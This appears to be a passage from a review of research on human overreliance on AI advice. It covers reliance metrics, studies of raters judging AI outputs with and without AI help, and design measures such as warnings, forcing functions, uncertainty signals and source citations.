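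One way to measure overreliance is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Overreliance means a level higher than the ideal decision-maker's. The next step is to calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would score if it had to choose the AI's answer exactly as often as the person did. The gap between this restricted score and the ideal decision-maker's unrestricted score is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted score and the person's actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Both losses are expressed as shares of the most that anyone could gain by combining the person's answers with the AI's.

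A rough version for AI B shows the idea. The user rejected three answers. If all three had been wrong ones, the user would have scored 98 instead of 94, so four points of loss came from rejecting the wrong answers and only two from rejecting too few. (This flatters the ideal decision-maker, who would have to recognise every error.)

Guo and colleagues applied the method to the law school questions in Bansal's study of explanations. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all the loss came from failing to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If that is typical, simply telling people to trust AI less will not achieve much, because they need help to see which answers are wrong.

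The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. Nearly every question in these experiments was unique, so Guo's main estimate assumes an ideal decision-maker with something close to hindsight. A more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

### Outputs and experiments that do not fit

The overreliance rate and Schemmer's two ratios treat every output as either right or wrong, so they work poorly for chatbot answers, which can be partly right. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains ten claims, two of them false, and the user corrects one false claim and keeps the rest. The overreliance rate is 50 per cent if each claim is counted separately, but 0 or 100 per cent if the answer is counted as a whole, depending on whether an edited answer counts as accepted. Passi and colleagues recommended strategy-graded reliance as a better fit, but Fok and Weld proposed it for other reasons, and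 it still depends on knowing what it means for the AI to do better than the user.

Experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. In Schemmer's experiment the AI was wrong half the time, and few people would keep using an AI like that. Schemmer's and Guo's methods both require a first answer from participants, which makes them think before they see the advice, whereas chatbot users often ask because they haven't thought about the question yet.

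A long series of similar tasks in a study may itself make people complacent. Someone who has judged fifty outputs for a flat fee has good reason to speed up, and the researcher may then mistake boredom for trust in AI. Studies could test for this by spreading errors evenly through the series and comparing early and late answers. The results would still not apply well to someone who consults a chatbot twice a day, though they might to a content moderator or a paid rater of AI outputs.

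### People judging the work of AI systems

Companies now have people rate AI output to train their models and to check whether they behave safely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with and without AI help. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. For each question, they used the most common answer among three raters.

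The researchers tested two kinds of AI help for raters. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each and without ranking them. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit.

| Questions the raters got right | No help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller tasks (Gemini) |
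|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong on its own | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 per cent of the questions. Raters with its suggestions did 16 points worse on those, which lowered their overall score by about 5.6 points. They did 7.3 points better on the questions Sonnet got right, which raised it by about 4.8. This makes little difference to a company that just wants accurate labels, but it is a serious loss for one that employs people to catch its model's mistakes.

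The fall from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent is not an overreliance rate, because it covers questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and its suggestions to raters may sometimes have been better or worse than those answers. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped the raters. The researchers also ran each condition as a separate study and could not show that they had assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

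More direct evidence comes from cases where Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong but another suggestion on the list was right. Among raters who chose from the list, only 11 per cent picked the right one on questions about deception, and 16 per cent on questions about which of two replies a person had preferred. They did not see Sonnet's ranking, so they could not have been deferring to it. Apparently they found the wrong answers, or Sonnet's reasons for them, more convincing.

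On 12.7 per cent of all the questions, raters without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to make that choice automatically, mostly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. Across 260 combinations of data and method, the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 points lower on average than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

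### Does overreliance grow as AI improves?

As AI becomes more capable, the overreliance rate may rise, because users see fewer errors and stop looking for them, and the errors that remain are harder to spot. The number of accepted errors can still fall, as the example of AI A and AI B shows. But people also give a better AI more to do. The user accepts a third as many wrong answers per hundred from AI B, so if they ask it more than three times as many questions, they accept more wrong answers in total than they did from AI A. Each error may also do more damage if some of the new tasks are ones that nobody would have trusted to AI A.

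There is little evidence directly comparing stronger and weaker models. Antipov (2026), in *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ*, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes an analysis of the ChatBench experiment, in which 643 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral problems, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. AI help raised their accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. But GPT-4o scored 88.4 per cent alone and 85.1 per cent with a person, while people made no noticeable difference to Llama's accuracy. The analysts calculated that participants gave the models' advice about a quarter of the weight they should have given it.

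So these people under-relied on the stronger model, at least judging by the final score. They could still have had a high overreliance rate, since the user of AI B also scores lower than the AI alone while accepting four of its five errors. Both models are now old, and people who have since grown used to better ones may defer to AI more readily.

Shi's study cannot settle the question either. The researchers did not compare weaker and stronger versions of a model, and they left out tasks on which a model scored 70 per cent or more in screening, so that both people and models would have room to improve. Their raters were therefore judging AI that was about as accurate as they were. The study did not test Bainbridge's "impossible task", in which people check decisions that a machine makes better than they do. Overreliance is also hardest to measure in that situation, because someone has to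 know which of the AI's answers were wrong.

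## What reduces overreliance, and what backfires

*Overreliance Mechanisms and Mitigations* (2026), a set of notes on the 2022 review, quotes four of its recommendations to companies. They should make sure users know at least the basics of how an AI feature works, and use onboarding (introductory screens and tutorials) to tell them that overreliance is common. They should also nudge users to reflect on their own thinking, and monitor overreliance after release, because trust in AI changes over time. *Overreliance Mechanisms and Mitigations* criticises Microsoft's own training modules for offering only generic advice to verify outputs.

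Monitoring is probably the hardest of the four, because a company can easily log how often users accept an output but rarely knows which accepted outputs were wrong.

### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Many products carry a notice such as "AI-generated content might be incorrect", which Vorvoreanu calls the "warning sticker strategy". She thinks users have learned that AI content might be incorrect, but the notice leaves out that an answer may also be incomplete.

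*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples, but it was always wrong about one mix of cells, which came up ten times. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the mix that the AI got wrong.

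| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
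| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that companies should stress an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The difference between the group told the error rate and the group told the accuracy was in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. Only the group told the AI was "20% wrong" and the group given no message differed significantly, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

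The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment but not in the third, though the wording and task were the same. Vicente and Matute still credit it with stopping people from picking up the AI's bias, because after the AI was turned off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning made the difference.

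In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on the samples that the AI got right, so the messages had no apparent downside. However, people could do this task well without help. Where users need the AI, a warning that makes them ignore it could do harm.

### Making people stop and think

Users may forget a warning given at the start of a task by the time an error appears. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes users stop and think before they accept an output. The idea comes from medicine, where examples are checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

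Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredients, suggested replacements, and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In the first design, participants chose an answer and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion and were told that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

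People using these designs relied on wrong suggestions significantly less than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thought, benefited most. Such people also adopted fewer errors in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so the designs gave less help to those who most needed it.

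Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM for its article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that doctors and lawyers may put up with this kind of friction, but consumers typically abandon products that demand mental effort. The article also describes a later system from the Harvard group that uses probe questions to estimate how much each user relies on the AI and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily, which would at least spare careful users the delay.

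Forcing functions are harder to design for long outputs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, tested them on plans, the lists of steps an AI proposes before carrying out a task. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying council minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

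Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, which did worse than no question. Only the difference between those two questions was statistically significant. The paper's summary says that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", which readers could take to mean that it beat having no question, but that difference was not statistically significant.

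After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question, the reverse of the unadjusted ranking. The adjusted analysis also shows people doing better on the plans with errors, although they actually did worse on them. One possible explanation is that the outcome is coded backwards. If so, the assumptions question did lead to more accurate feedback than no question, and the study supports forcing functions more than it appears to.

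People rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it didn't produce the best results. Buçinca's experiment also found that users' preferences were a poor guide to what worked. The what-if question's poor results cast some doubt on a suggestion in Passi and colleagues' 2024 synthesis that products display questions beside AI claims. If a chatbot says technology stocks give the highest returns, for example, the product might ask when they would not.

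### Showing where the AI is unsure

Forcing functions slow users down even when the AI's answer is correct. If an AI could flag its doubtful answers, users could save their effort for those.

The simplest way to signal uncertainty is to have the AI say it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues, including Vorvoreanu, tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). According to Passi and colleagues' summary, first-person doubt reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and could make users more accurate, though also slower and less confident in the system. They also report that in an experiment by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), hesitant explanations lowered users' confidence in the AI's answers by about 25 per cent, bringing it closer to the AI's real accuracy.

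All of this depends on the AI expressing uncertainty about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Passi and colleagues warned that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy and tended to be too high. They were describing models from 2023 and early 2024, but the risk remains because users have no independent way to tell whether a model's stated confidence is reliable.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI fact-checker's verdict or do more research. They chose the claims so that the AI's displayed certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used its verdict 63 per cent of the time when certainty was high and 47 per cent when it was low. They had no reason to suspect that the displayed certainty was useless, and most customers wouldn't either.

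A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word it generates, and a product can also highlight the ones with low probability as doubtful. Passi and colleagues describe two experiments with this method, both from 2023. In *Comparing traditional and LLM-based search for consumer choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research cars with a chatbot. Highlighting more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the chatbot was wrong. In *Generation probabilities are not enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the same kind of highlighting gave programmers no significant benefit.

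A likely reason is that low probability means different things in the two tasks. When a model assigns low probability to a car's dimensions, they may well be wrong, but a low-probability variable name in a program may just be one of many that would work. Vasconcelos's team had more success when they highlighted the code that programmers were likely to edit. Programmers then finished faster, made more targeted changes and wrote code that passed more tests.

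### Making answers easier to check

People often skip checks because of the effort, so another approach is to lower this verification cost. Passi and colleagues favoured this in 2024, on the strength of experiments like these:

- In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had an AI write critiques of AI-generated summaries. People who saw the critiques found 50 per cent more mistakes.
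- In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues gave fact-checkers the case for and against each claim. This improved accuracy by about 20 per cent where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong.
- In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), Goyal, Briakou and colleagues added background information. If an AI names Johnny Cash as a Canadian singer, for instance, the background might be that he was American. People with this information agreed with 47 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 61 per cent for people without it.

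The models behind these results are now outdated. A critique helps only when the AI can detect a fault that the user would miss, so a 50 per cent gain on a 2022 model's summaries may not carry over to the subtler mistakes of a 2026 model. In Shi's October 2026 study, which used newer systems but a different kind of help, raters with AI assistance caught fewer of the AI's errors than raters without it.

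Even at the time, the aids had side effects. In Si's study, participants were convinced by explanations that contained contradictions and made-up claims. In Goyal's, background information made participants more confident in their own judgement even when the information was wrong, and highlighting the relevant parts brought no improvement.

Warren and colleagues placed two documents that the AI had used beside each of its verdicts, and people could open them with one click. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed links to outside sources. In this study, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. That is encouraging, though these participants were paid to spend half an hour judging claims. In pilot sessions, people had become so absorbed in the evidence that they ignored the AI, and the researchers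 had to redesign the task to bring their attention back to it.

Participants still used the AI's wrong verdicts 36 per cent of the time. The rate was 36 per cent without an explanation, 32 per cent with a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 39 per cent with a justification of its verdict, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants opened all the evidence only 55 to 57 per cent of the time when they got an explanation, compared with 83 per cent when they didn't. Every group could open the evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the evidence itself reduced overreliance.

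### How Microsoft's advice changed

Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft's researchers shifted some of the burden from the user to the product. The 2022 recommendations focused largely on what users should know, while the 2024 synthesis of about 50 papers focused more on how much work it takes to check an answer. Later that year Vorvoreanu described three problems her team had seen in its own research, and Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, turned the barriers they had observed into three design goals. The same goals form the core of the guide for product teams, *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, a technical report by Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025).

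| Design goal | Problem Vorvoreanu described | Measures the guide suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic mental models | People think of generative AI as a kind of web search | Introductory screens, tooltips, disclaimers |
| Signals of when to verify | People are not inclined to check | Highlighted words, confirmation dialogues, AI critiques |
| Easier verification | Many people find checking difficult | Sources and explanations that are easy to find and use |

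Before choosing any of these, teams are supposed to estimate how often the AI makes mistakes, how hard they are to spot, and what happens when users miss them. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that would follow a missed mistake. The guide covers only products whose answers draw on a reliable data source, such as a company database or web search results.

Microsoft recommends testing verification aids by measuring accuracy, time on task and satisfaction. Buçinca's results show that the best design for accuracy may score worst on satisfaction and will often be the slowest as well, so a team under pressure to please users would have reason to drop it.

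### Why a remedy can backfire

All of Microsoft's later reports warn that measures against overreliance can increase it. The clearest example is sources, whose mere presence can make people trust an answer more, according to the guide. Vorvoreanu's explanation is that citations look like those in a research paper, which few people feel the need to check. A user who sees a footnote may assume that someone has already checked it.

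*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, seems to contradict this. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Both findings could be true. Warren and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the researchers had checked the sources for accuracy and people opened them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. They suspect that much of the benefit came from how credible the sources looked. Ordinary chatbots may cite sources that don't support the answer or don't exist, and readers who judge those sources by appearance will be misled.

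Measures to reduce overreliance can also make people reject correct answers. Passi and colleagues point out that critiques expose more of an AI's mistakes, which lowers users' opinion of its work. They also advise against using every measure at once, because the extra effort and friction add up.

Suspicion can lead people to reject an AI's correct outputs as well as its wrong ones. Warren's participants declined to use 64 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts and 27 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.4. People with that ratio who chose the opposite verdict whenever they declined would be more accurate than the AI only if it was right less than about 71 per cent of the time. In the experiment, participants who declined did more research instead. That is a sensible response to doubt when there is time for it, but many users of a more accurate AI would not have the time or need to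 do it.

### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. The 2022 review similarly advises telling users that overreliance is common. Vicente and Matute object that current legislation relies on human oversight without defining adequate supervision or the skills an overseer needs.

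Their experiments give reason to doubt that knowing the AI makes mistakes will reduce overreliance much by itself. In the first, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22 per cent of the time. The true figure was 17 per cent, and theirs was the closest estimate of any group, yet they made the most errors on the samples that the AI got wrong. In the third, more than 80 per cent of the people who used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes. When the label it showed above the picture was wrong, they still misclassified about a third of the samples, compared with 4 per cent for people without the AI.

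Admittedly, these experiments warned people about AI errors, while Article 14 is about the human tendency to accept them. Someone who understands that tendency might watch for it in themselves. Teaching doctors about biases in diagnosis is a similar approach, but according to research that Buçinca and colleagues cite, it improved accuracy less than measures that made doctors stop and think when making a decision.

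Awareness is also easy to document, since an employer can run a training session and keep the attendance list. Adding known errors to an overseer's ordinary work and counting how many they catch would be more useful. It would also take more effort, and some employers might not like the results.
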